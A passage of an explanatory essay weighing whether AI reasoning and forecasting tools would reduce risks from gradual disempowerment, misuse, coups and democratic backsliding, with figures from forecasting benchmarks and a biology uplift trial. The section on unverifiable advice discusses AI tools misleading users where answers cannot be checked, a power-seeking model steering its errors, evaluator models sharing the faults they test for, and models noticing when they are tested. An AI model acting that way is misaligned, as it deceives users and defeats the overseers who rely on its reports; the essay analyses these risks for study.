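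States have similar reasons to look after their citizens. Their need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged them to pay for schools and extend political rights. They also need their citizens' taxes. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and AI could put many more governments in that position.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. If a quarter of all workers go on strike, it loses 20% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies later replace most of that income, so that only 10% of revenue comes from people's work, the same strike costs it 2.5%. AI could also replace many of the police officers and soldiers who might have refused to break up the strike.

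This may not look like a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, and an economy that thrives by the usual measures. Citizens still vote, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In the worse versions, people eventually struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

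Other writers doubt that one stage has to lead to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people could keep their formal authority after losing their real influence, but it treats the loss as permanent only if they have also lost every realistic way to regain that influence. Dependence on AI therefore doesn't have to lead to permanent loss. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, says they all assume that technological progress continues without interruption, but people might interrupt it if they saw what was happening.

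### Whether noticing would be enough

In a hypothetical economy of a million firms, each with one owner, an owner would gain $1 million by handing the management of her firm to AI. Each handover does $10 million of damage by weakening people's influence, and all the owners share that damage equally. Her own share of the damage from her decision is only $10, so she hands over management. Every other owner does the same, and each gains $1 million but loses $10 million.

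Even with a perfect forecast of all this, she would have no reason to act differently, so her decision isn't a correctable mistake. But a law that stopped every firm from handing over would leave each owner $9 million better off, so legislators who failed to pass one might be making a correctable mistake. The tools would have to work mainly through collective decisions, such as passing that law, even though millions of private decisions cause the problem.

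Some owners might keep people in charge out of principle. Suppose their firms start with half the economy and grow by 3% a year, while the rest grow by 8%. After 20 years, their firms would have only 28% of the economy, even if the owners understood the problem from the beginning. Countries are under similar pressure. If a government makes its own firms keep people in charge, they may lose business to foreign firms, and if it keeps AI out of its army, it may fall behind its enemies.

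Kulveit and colleagues write that people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. Some remedies make things worse. If the state pays an income to everyone who loses their job, people come to depend on the government, which no longer relies on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

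An early warning would still help a lot, because it would reach people while they could do something about the problem. A strike that costs the government 20% of its revenue might force it to negotiate, but a later one that costs 2.5% probably wouldn't. A briefing assistant could also help legislators see that an income scheme would leave people without bargaining power, and look for one that left them some.

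That warning may be hard to produce while the losses of control are still small. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting, or studies that follow the same institutions for years, might detect the trend in time. But researchers would first have to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and find the tipping points.

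There is no agreed measure of human influence, and choosing one requires value judgements about whose influence counts and over what. Developers can train and score a forecasting system on elections or inflation because the results eventually become known, but nobody will publish a figure for how much influence citizens had in 2026. If people asked the system about economic growth and crime instead, it might accurately predict good news on both while their influence declined.

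Measurement is also only one of the three remedies that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists from Kulveit and colleagues' paper: estimating how disempowered people are, preventing AI from gaining too much influence, and strengthening human influence. Reasoning tools are best suited to the first. The other two require somebody to give up profit or power, so this risk probably involves fewer correctable mistakes than misalignment does. The correctable mistakes in gradual disempowerment are spread across whole electorates, which a tool for a few hundred officials would not reach.

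### Advice that nobody can check

Reasoning tools would run on the same kind of AI models that create these dangers. Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for the possibility that powerful tools mislead people without anyone noticing. This could happen even if the tools had no hostile goals. If a developer trains an AI research assistant on users' ratings, and users prefer explanations that feel satisfying, the assistant will learn to give satisfying explanations whether or not they are correct. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it.

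Forethought worries most about conceptual research, where even the user may be unable to tell a real clarification from a pleasing one. It worries less about forecasting because forecasts can eventually be checked against events, though it notes that very long-range forecasts are also hard to check. It is similarly hard to check whether an AI system has hidden goals or whether people are losing control of their institutions, so the tools may be least reliable on the questions that matter most for these two risks. If the underlying model were also seeking power, its errors might not be random, because it could mislead people specifically where they couldn't check its answers.

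The regulator from the earlier example shows how much damage this could do. She had a free test that caught 90% of dangerous systems and gave a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. Now suppose the test runs on an AI model that sometimes shares the fault of the dangerous system it is testing. Whenever it does, the test gives no alarm. The regulator doesn't know this and trusts the test as much as before.

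| Share of dangerous systems whose fault the test shares | Chance that she approves a dangerous system | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 6.2 |
| Half | 11% | 1.7 |
| All | 20% | −2.8 |

Without a test, she would have blocked every system and got a value of 0. If the test has the same fault as more than about 69% of dangerous systems, she would do better without it. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply here, because it assumes she knows how reliable the evidence is.

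She could use a test built on an older model or another company's model, which would be less likely to share the fault. That fits Finnveden's suggestion that people might trust systems of one capability level while worrying about the next. But companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, so their models may share the fault anyway, and an older model may be too weak to detect faults in a much more capable one.

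Developers already use AI to help assess the risks of AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive as "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It also includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, evaluates the risk assessment. This review might catch errors that people missed, but it can't count as independent. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may notice they are being tested more often than it believes they do. In its February policy, Anthropic also warned that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, people should consider whether AI has manipulated the key evidence.

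When AI systems help to build and judge their successors, small errors may shrink or grow. Over ten generations, a bias of one percentage point would fall to about a tenth of a point if it shrank by a fifth each time, or rise to about six points if it grew by a fifth each time. Users might not be able to tell which was happening without known answers to compare the results with.

Forethought proposes several remedies. Researchers could work out what it means for a tool to be well calibrated on questions with no clear answer, and study how current tools fail. They could also look for training methods that give some reason to expect accurate answers, such as having a system learn by playing against itself. Developers could let outsiders audit their tools to settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. Ideally, the organisations building the tools should gain nothing from misleading their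 users.

These proposals still lack much detail, and Forethought says it has no clear picture of what the solutions look like. When there is no known answer, the basic way to check quality is human judgement, which Forethought expects to become disproportionately expensive as AI does more of the development work. It also concedes that few organisations have both good incentives and enough computing power. As a compromise, it suggests that smaller groups could publish evaluations of tools that richer companies build. These evaluations would expose many ordinary faults, but evaluators can't score a tool on questions they can't answer themselves.

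*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems provide an audit trail for each conclusion, including the evidence, how much weight each piece received, and what would invalidate the conclusion. A minister could then ask an expert to check the step she doubted. But the paper also points out that the reasoning current models display may be a plausible explanation for an answer the model had already reached. An audit trail made of such explanations would make a misleading brief more convincing.

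### Judgement that people stop using

A reliable tool could still speed up gradual disempowerment, because the process consists of people handing tasks to AI that does them better. Forethought warns that people who leave their thinking to AI may lose the ability to think critically. Marchal and colleagues add that an assistant that solves problems before a user has put them into words could weaken the user's curiosity. If whole fields of knowledge became too complicated for people to follow, they would depend on AI even to check AI's claims.

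Better results could hide a decline in people's ability to catch an AI's errors. Suppose an official's AI adviser is wrong about 10% of decisions, and she catches 60% of its errors, so 4% of decisions go wrong. A few years later the adviser is wrong about only 5% of decisions, but she is out of practice and catches just 30% of its errors, so 3.5% go wrong. Nobody complains, because results have improved slightly, but she is now half as likely to notice when the adviser is wrong. If somebody tampered with it, or its goals began to diverge from hers, she would be much less able to stop it.

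Finnveden points to a longer-term danger. Until now, people and groups have needed reasonably accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence, though he says the link has never been close. If AI could make all their decisions for them, their own beliefs could become much less accurate without putting them at a disadvantage. He isn't sure how important this pressure toward accuracy has been, but finds it hard to rule out that it has been important.

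*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that deferring to AI isn't disempowering in itself. A patient who follows good medical advice, for example, may get what she wants. The study also predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI working alone. If those teams outperformed everyone else even though their human members had lost control over the values behind their work, a growing share of important work would drift away from human values.

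Designers can try to prevent this. The briefing assistant in Forethought's sketches leaves the decision with its user, and Marchal and colleagues suggest features that make people reflect and learn actively. But thinking takes time. A minister who works through the evidence before reading the assistant's recommendation might need two days for a decision that her rival makes in an hour by accepting the recommendation. If the assistant is nearly always right, he will get more done, and voters may see little reason to prefer her.

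## Misuse and power concentration: outcomes that somebody wants

A terrorist who wants mass death hasn't misjudged the consequences of releasing a pathogen. A president who cancels an election to stay in power may also understand exactly what she is doing. AI reasoning tools can reduce these risks mainly by helping the people who try to stop them, but they may also help the terrorist and the president.

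An AI reasoning tool could change the minds of more of the people involved in a seizure of power than in an attack. This is because a seizure of power has usually needed thousands of people to cooperate or at least not intervene, while an attack may need only a handful, who hide from everyone else.

### Whose mistakes matter in a biological attack

Five non-biologists who wanted to start a pandemic would need instructions, materials, practical skill and enough time to finish before anyone noticed.

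Other people have several chances to stop someone who is trying to cause a pandemic. AI companies decide what their models will help with and how hard their safeguards are to bypass. Officials decide which synthetic DNA orders suppliers must check. Intelligence analysts decide which warning signs to pursue, and health ministries decide how much to spend on detecting outbreaks early. Nearly all of these defenders want to prevent a pandemic, so the gaps they leave are often mistakes they can correct.

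The five attackers also make mistakes, which makes everyone else safer. They may choose a method that can't work, trust a bad source, or waste months on something an expert would have known to avoid. A briefing assistant that looks for weaknesses in a minister's plan could also look for them in the attackers' plan.

Better reasoning might occasionally deter an attacker. Someone with a political aim, for example, could learn that the disease he planned to release would kill his own supporters. But this wouldn't deter someone who wanted to kill indiscriminately, and an attacker who learned that one plan would fail might look for a better one.

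### What AI help did for novices

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no AI, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

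In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI probably did help, but modestly.

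The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise these errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and later models are much more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which real attackers would have to obtain.

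In a companion study to the trial, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both figures and expected AI to more than double the success rate. An official who relied on their forecast would have thought these models more dangerous in a beginner's hands than the trial suggests they were. One bad forecast doesn't discredit forecasting, but defenders learned from an experiment that good forecasters were wrong about a question with few precedents. An AI company could make the opposite mistake and underestimate the danger if it treated the result as reassurance about its 2026 models.

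Even slight help to attackers would cancel the benefit of reasoning tools. If half the risk of misuse comes from defenders' correctable mistakes, and the tools reach a fifth of the relevant decisions and correct a tenth of the mistakes there, they cut the risk by 1%. Making attackers 1% more likely to succeed would undo that. The trial's central estimate for general-purpose models was an improvement of about 40% on a typical task. Reasoning tools would add only a fraction of that, since attackers can already use the models, but a fortieth of it would be enough to cancel the benefit.

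### Screening DNA orders

The obvious direct measure is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This can stop attackers who need to order DNA, however well they reason, unless they find a supplier that doesn't screen.

If 70% of suppliers screen their orders and catch 90% of the dangerous ones, attackers who pick a supplier at random have a 37% chance of getting what they need (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3). Attackers who know which suppliers don't screen are certain to get it. A law that made every supplier screen would cut the chance to 10% in both cases.

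Now an official uses a reasoning tool that shows how large the gap is, and this raises the chance of the law from 40% to 50%. The attackers' chance of getting the DNA would be:

| | Attackers pick a supplier at random | Attackers know who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of the law | 26% | 64% |
| 50% chance of the law | 24% | 55% |
| Law certain | 10% | 10% |

If the tool helps only the official, it reduces the danger in either column. If it also shows the attackers where the gap is, their chance of success rises from 26% to 55%, so the world would be safer without the tool. The table slightly overstates the law's benefit, because attackers could place several orders or look for another source of DNA, though each order would risk alerting the police.

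Legislators still have to pass the law. If officials have left the gap open because they don't understand it, a reasoning tool could help most against misuse by explaining it to them in a confidential briefing. Most of the protection would then come from the screening.

Analysts who try to warn of an attack have a harder task, because real attackers are rare. A system might monitor a million groups, ten of which are planning a biological attack. If it detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent group in a thousand, the analysts get about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. Suppliers' reports of suspicious DNA orders could help narrow these down. If such orders came from 80% of the real attackers and one in a thousand of the other groups, checking the alerts against them would leave about eight groups, seven of them real attackers. Without such data, even excellent reasoning about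 the 1,009 alerts might not be enough to identify the attackers.

### Hadshar's case on coups and backsliding

*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* argues that better reasoning would make it harder to stage a coup or to carry out democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders gradually remove the limits on their own power.

Control of information has played a significant part in coups and democratic backsliding, so Hadshar expects it to matter again. She thinks it will matter more with AI, because AI could make people's understanding much better than it has ever been and make both good and bad reasoning more self-reinforcing.

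Hadshar's main argument is that if everyone correctly understood their own interests, a leader who wanted to concentrate power would find it hard to win a referendum or a majority in the legislature, unless concentrating power really was in most people's interests. Courts and legislatures, which respond to public opinion, would also be more willing to resist. She recognises two exceptions. A leader might be so powerful that unpopularity didn't matter, though she asks why people wouldn't have anticipated this and organised against it. Or the leader might collude with powerful private interests against everyone else.

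The tools can help even if only some people use them. Some, such as those that trace claims to their sources, do much of their good when most people trust them. But Hadshar thinks lawyers, economists and academics could use the same tools to make their advice far more effective, and that a few important decision-makers could benefit greatly from a good AI adviser. Her clearest example is journalists with automated tools for searching public information. If a country has 50 investigative journalists, and each has a 2% chance of uncovering a plot in time, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them will. If each journalist's chance were 3%, the overall chance would be about 78%.

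This is deliberately only the favourable case, and the research Hadshar cites gives it mixed support.

### What officers believe about each other

Hadshar cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh for the claim that control of information is central to coups. In *Seizing power*, Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He found that coups tended to succeed when the plotters could make their victory look inevitable.

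He treats a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in such a game, everyone has an incentive to do what the others are doing. A colonel who backs the losing side may go to prison or be shot, so he tries to work out which side other officers will choose. If only ten of 100 commanders want a coup but each expects the rest to join, all 100 may join, and the coup succeeds. The same commanders, with the same preferences, will let the coup fail if each expects the rest to stay loyal.

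This supports Hadshar's view that information matters, but the information that matters most is what officers believe about one another. A tool that showed how few commanders wanted the coup could expose the plotters' bluff. But a widely trusted forecasting system that gave the coup a 70% chance of success could persuade enough commanders to join to make the forecast come true. Forethought thinks such self-fulfilling forecasts won't be a serious problem until people trust AI forecasters very deeply. Supporters of the tools want people to trust good forecasters, though, so the problem would become more likely if they got what they wanted.

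Accurate information may help coup plotters. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises Singh's account of why they failed. They had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side spread misinformation that made them look weak and claimed that many of their soldiers were deserting. The hardliners called off an attack on the parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would disobey. A good fact-checker might have given them the confidence to attack.

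Singh also concludes that civilians hardly matter during a coup unless they can influence officers, and that street protests are unlikely to stop one. If he is right, an informed public would have to prevent the coup before it began. Even that may be hard, because people who reject military rule in a poll may still support a coup later. Good Authority's reviewer had argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because an overwhelming majority of citizens rejected military rule, but conceded after a reply from Singh that such polls were a poor guide.

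Turkey's failed coup of 2016 supports Hadshar's argument better. As Orbach describes it, the rebels captured a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Orbach thinks Singh should reconsider his conclusions about protest. He also points out that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that plotters in Ghana in 1967 gained control of the messaging but still failed when officers loyal to the government arrested them.

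Orbach's own example is a rebellion by young Japanese officers in Tokyo in February 1936. On the first day, the army's leaders seemed divided and some undecided officers were considering joining the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down. He was considered divine, so nobody influential could go on supporting it. An AI system that officers trusted nearly as much could also show them all which side was going to win. That could end a coup, or help it succeed if the plotters controlled the system.

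### Four routes to backsliding

Hadshar's discussion of backsliding relies on *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* (Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, 2025), which compares fifteen countries and identifies four routes.

| Route | How it works | Where an informed public could help |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative capture | A disciplined ruling party passes laws that weaken courts, the media and the opposition | Voters could see the threat sooner and deny the party its majority |
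| Plebiscitary override | A popular leader uses referendums to get round the legislature | Voters could reject the proposals |
| Executive power grab | The leader closes or bypasses other institutions | People could protest, but the leader doesn't ask for their approval |
| Elite collusion | Rival politicians share power at the citizens' expense | Exposing the deals could provoke protests or an electoral defeat |

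Legislative capture is the most common route, and reasoning tools look most useful against it. It can start with small changes to legislative procedure, or with long bills that mix harmless and dangerous measures. Riedl and colleagues write that citizens and opposition parties can find these changes hard to recognise, and that uncertainty about the threat makes the opposition slower to unite. A briefing assistant that compared every clause of a 900-page bill with existing law could save them months.

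If an informed public blocks a gradual takeover, the leader may attempt an abrupt power grab instead. Riedl and colleagues say that leaders who attempt power grabs generally lack the support to change the law through parliament or a referendum. An abrupt attempt would still be progress, because power grabs are easier to see and tend to succeed only when the opposition and other institutions are weak.

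Many of the failures that Riedl and colleagues describe had causes other than ignorance. Venezuela's opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, which gave Hugo Chávez complete control of the legislature. In 2007 he lost a referendum on letting presidents stand for re-election indefinitely, partly because he hadn't offered the same right to mayors and governors, who seem to have understood that they had little to gain from getting their voters out. Two years later he included them and won.

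Voters may also knowingly support an undemocratic candidate. In the experiments reported in Graham and Svolik's *Democracy in America* (2020), people chose between candidates, and one who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of the vote. The loss was only 3.5% when the candidates had the combinations of party and policy that American elections usually offer. A candidate heading for 54% would still win after a loss of that size.

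These voters already had the relevant fact. Hadshar could reply that they hadn't understood how much losing democracy would eventually harm them, and that a tool that helped them think it through might change their votes. But helping voters do that is much more ambitious than checking facts, and they might still decide that keeping the other party out was worth that harm.

### Force and the failure to act together

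Tunisia shows that people can understand a power grab and still be unable to stop it. In 2021 President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister, closed parliament and intervened in the courts. According to Riedl and colleagues, judges protested, but Saied ignored their rulings and nobody could enforce them. The army supported him. Secular parties refused to work with the main Islamist party, and many citizens were too tired of the whole political class to want to defend it.

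AI could make an informed public easier to ignore. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that people without jobs would lose the power to strike, and that people with ordinary weapons could do nothing against a fully automated army. A government might then cancel an election without serious consequences. She also noted that a ruler wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since single battalions have sometimes taken over countries by convincing everyone else that they had already won.

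She answered the first of her own exceptions by saying that people should see such a concentration of force coming. A simple model shows why the timing matters. In it, a ruler needs several commanders to carry out an illegal order, and any one of them can stop it by refusing. Each has a 10% chance of refusing, and better information raises that chance to 20%.

- With 20 human commanders, the chance that they all obey falls from 12% to 1%.
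- With AI in place of 18 of them, it falls from 81% to 64%.
- With AI in place of all 20, the order goes through whatever anyone knows.

The tools can still help while as few as two people can refuse, but most of the protection is gone by then. To keep it, people would have to stop the ruler from replacing the commanders, or make sure that the AI systems also refused illegal orders. Hadshar supports work on the second option, known as law-following AI. That work is targeted, though a reasoning tool might help persuade a legislature to require such systems.

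Hadshar doubts that all the powerful people who stand to lose their influence will resist. She thinks AI could make anyone with capital so rich that the leading group could buy off potential opponents. Others might be distracted by a war or mass unemployment, or might be unable to tell an ordinary corrupt deal from one that would permanently remove their power. A reasoning tool could help with that last problem if it could get information about deals that the people involved were trying to hide.

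### Power without a plot

Hadshar also describes ways for power to become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. In one, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the technology companies. Few people have jobs, so candidates compete by promising larger state payments. Voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what everyone else believes.

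Economic growth could have a similar effect. If one company had 1% of the world economy and doubled in size every year while the rest grew by 3%, it would have more than half after seven years and about 99% after fourteen. It might do this without breaking any laws. Hadshar thinks this route probably requires AI to improve itself very quickly, but several of the other routes don't.

The economic routes to concentrated power involve more correctable mistakes than a coup does. Voters might ask for a share in political control as well as larger payments if they realised they were about to lose their influence. Hadshar thinks people's understanding may matter more when change is slower, because it takes time for anyone to turn an information advantage into a lot of power. If she had to pick one area of work on power concentration, it would be improving that understanding, because it helps with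 both power grabs and the economic routes. She is very uncertain, and she expects powerful people to act strategically in practice.

### When the strongest have the best tools

So far, everyone has had equally good tools. Hadshar expects governments and large companies to have better models, more data and far more computing power than the people trying to hold them to account. A rich organisation that wants to understand something complicated now has to wait for human researchers, but with AI it could put millions of copies of a model to work at once.

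AI reasoning tools could leave everyone better informed but democracy less safe if a faction trying to take over gains more from its private models than its opponents gain from the tools. In a crude model, the faction's chance of taking over equals its ability divided by the combined ability of the faction and its opponents. If the faction has an ability of 1 and its opponents 9, the chance is 10%. Tools that double both abilities leave the chance at 10%. But if the opponents' ability doubles to 18 while private models raise the faction's to 10, the chance rises to 10/28, or about 36%.

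80,000 Hours recognises this danger but expects the tools to prevent bad outcomes more often than they cause them, because it thinks truly malicious people are uncommon. It adds that people may be more willing to cooperate if AI makes everyone much richer.

That reply is convincing about ordinary policy mistakes but much weaker for catastrophes, because one success can be enough. If ten million people use a tool and one in 100,000 of them wants to commit mass murder, that is 100 people. If each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Well-meaning users offset this risk only if they can stop an attack. Counting how often a tool helps is also the wrong measure, since a tool that prevented a hundred bad laws could still do more harm than good if it helped create one permanent dictatorship.

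The people who might seize power aren't a random sample of humanity either. Hadshar suggests that the desire for power may go together with traits such as sadism and a lack of empathy. Wealth may not satisfy someone who wants to control other people, since control, unlike money, can't grow for everyone at once. 80,000 Hours' reply has some force, but only while a ruler still needs many human helpers. If most people mean well and understand what the ruler is doing, some of those helpers will refuse.

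### A trusted tool that nobody can replace

A tool built to defend against concentrated power could end up concentrating it. Forethought uses the term "trust lock-in" for when people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust and then find it hard to change. Wide use makes people trust a tool, which leads more people to adopt it. Someone with a political agenda could present a biased tool as a neutral one. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool would arrive first, and that its owner's commercial interests would bias it towards recommending itself over its rivals.

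Suppose each person values a fact-checker for its accuracy, scored out of 100, plus half a point for every 1% of the population that uses it, because sharing a source with others is useful. The old tool scores 70 for accuracy and is used by 90% of people, so it is worth 115. A new one scores 90 but is used by only 10%, so it is worth 95. Nobody wants to switch, although the new tool would be worth 140 if everyone did. The remaining users have a reason to switch only once 30% of people use the new tool.

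Even a tool that earned its trust honestly could be misused later. A government could pressure its owner, or a new owner could change its answers to a few political questions while keeping it accurate on everything else. Its long record of accuracy would then make the false answers more persuasive. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that obvious bias might be less dangerous than subtle bias, because people would stop using a plainly unreliable system. She expects events to move so fast that journalists and courts will have little choice but to let AI filter what they read.

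### Wide access and open auditing

To address unequal access, 80,000 Hours proposes making the tools widely available and helping important institutions use them. Hadshar would give very good AI systems to legislatures and courts, so that the executive branch isn't the only part of government that has them, and to investigative journalists. She also wants companies and governments to be more open about what they are doing, and computing power to be more widely shared. Without those changes, a court might have the same software as the executive but only a thousandth of the computing power to run it, and no access to the relevant documents.

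Wide access to AI reasoning tools helps prevent a small group from gaining an overwhelming advantage, but it also gives more potential attackers capable help. The best policy probably depends on the tool. A tool that traces political claims to their sources would give a terrorist little help, so its developers could safely offer it to everyone. An assistant that is good at planning complicated projects, or at finding gaps in a country's defences, is much riskier. Its developers could offer it first to courts, public-health agencies and other defenders, but somebody would have to decide who counted as a defender, and a government could use that decision to exclude its critics.

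Forethought's proposed outside audits are also meant to guard against trust lock-in. Auditors would examine how a system works and measure how it behaves, which would give developers less reason to build misleading tools. Forethought doesn't think worries about lock-in should stop people from building early tools, because some tool will be first anyway.

Auditors can find that a tool treats one party's claims more harshly than another's, but their findings apply only to the version they examined. An owner could change the system the day before an election, so auditors would need continuing access, and users would need a second tool they could switch to quickly. Publishing the whole system would make it easier to inspect and replace. That is probably worth doing for a source tracer, but publishing a powerful planning assistant would also let attackers remove its safeguards.

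## Whether the tools change what people believe and decide

Accuracy is the first step between an AI tool's forecast and an outcome, and researchers have measured it in some detail. Many experiments have also tested whether the tools improve people's beliefs. There is much less evidence about decisions. Most of it concerns small ones, such as whether to share a post, and no study measures whether the tools avert catastrophes.

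### Forecasting against the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a contest in which AI systems predict future events. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. A program writes the others from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The Institute grades each forecast by its Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

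In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101, where lower is better. AI had overtaken the general public by then. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017, about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

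AI probably caught up sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on the prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about novel, one-off events.

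However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The Institute estimates how they would have done on the current ones, and acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are competing against people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but a fair comparison does require people and machines to answer the same questions at the same time. The Institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

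Another problem is that entrants see the current market price for each prediction-market question, so a system can score well by copying it (Dominus, *The Copier Line*, 2026). By 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than the market prices, and none had clearly done better. Superforecasters hadn't clearly beaten the prices either, so this isn't a reason to prefer human forecasters. But a minister who asks about a new AI system in her country's hospitals will rarely have a market price to start from.

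The forecasting platform Metaculus compared people and AI more directly in early 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The bots' average head-to-head score was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero is a draw. In the second quarter of 2025 it had been −20.03. But nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot. That September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

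Speed may matter as much as accuracy. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take a person a week. If a government had three days to respond to a crisis, a slightly less accurate forecast on the first morning might be more useful than a better one that arrived too late.

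### Questions that are harder to score

The minister needs to know what will happen if she approves the hospital system, which is a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, says AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

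A correct answer to a conditional question can still mislead. If ministers usually approve only systems that did well in trials, approved systems will cause few incidents, so a forecaster may rightly predict few incidents if a particular system is approved. That forecast tells a minister little about what would happen if she approved the system after a bad trial. Researchers at the Institute are using a strategy game called Freeciv to find out whether AI can predict what a decision would cause. They can go back to a saved game, change one decision, and see what difference it makes.

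According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts count these misses as one piece of bad luck, because different AI abilities tend to advance together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies fails when a technology changes this quickly. If they are right, the tools may be least accurate about AI, the subject that most worries the tools' supporters.

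Finnveden worries that AI improves fastest where it gets plenty of feedback. Some critics go further and see hardly any progress in philosophy or long-term strategy, where a computer can't check the answers. They say that someone who gives an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field still can't trust its verdict on whether the conclusions are reasonable. Others expect models to improve at this as they get better at monitoring their own reasoning.

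The answers to forecasting questions can take months to arrive, but developers have found a way to test predictions sooner. As Hindustan Times describes it, they give a model only information from before a past event, ask it to predict the outcome, and see how different instructions or sources would have changed the prediction. They can repeat this as often as they like. The method doesn't work for a question like whether a treaty would keep people in control of AI for a century, because there is no archive of past answers to check against.

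Economics is somewhere in between. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tests how well language models predict the effect sizes that economists measured, using 3,068 results from 39 papers. More capable models seem to do better, although fewer of the results are recent enough that the newest models couldn't have seen them in training. The critics may therefore be too pessimistic about the social sciences, at least on questions that experiments will eventually settle.

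### What AI fact-checks do to beliefs

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes an early experiment in which Americans judged political headlines with or without help from ChatGPT. The help didn't significantly improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%. If "unsure" counts as a wrong answer, it was right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

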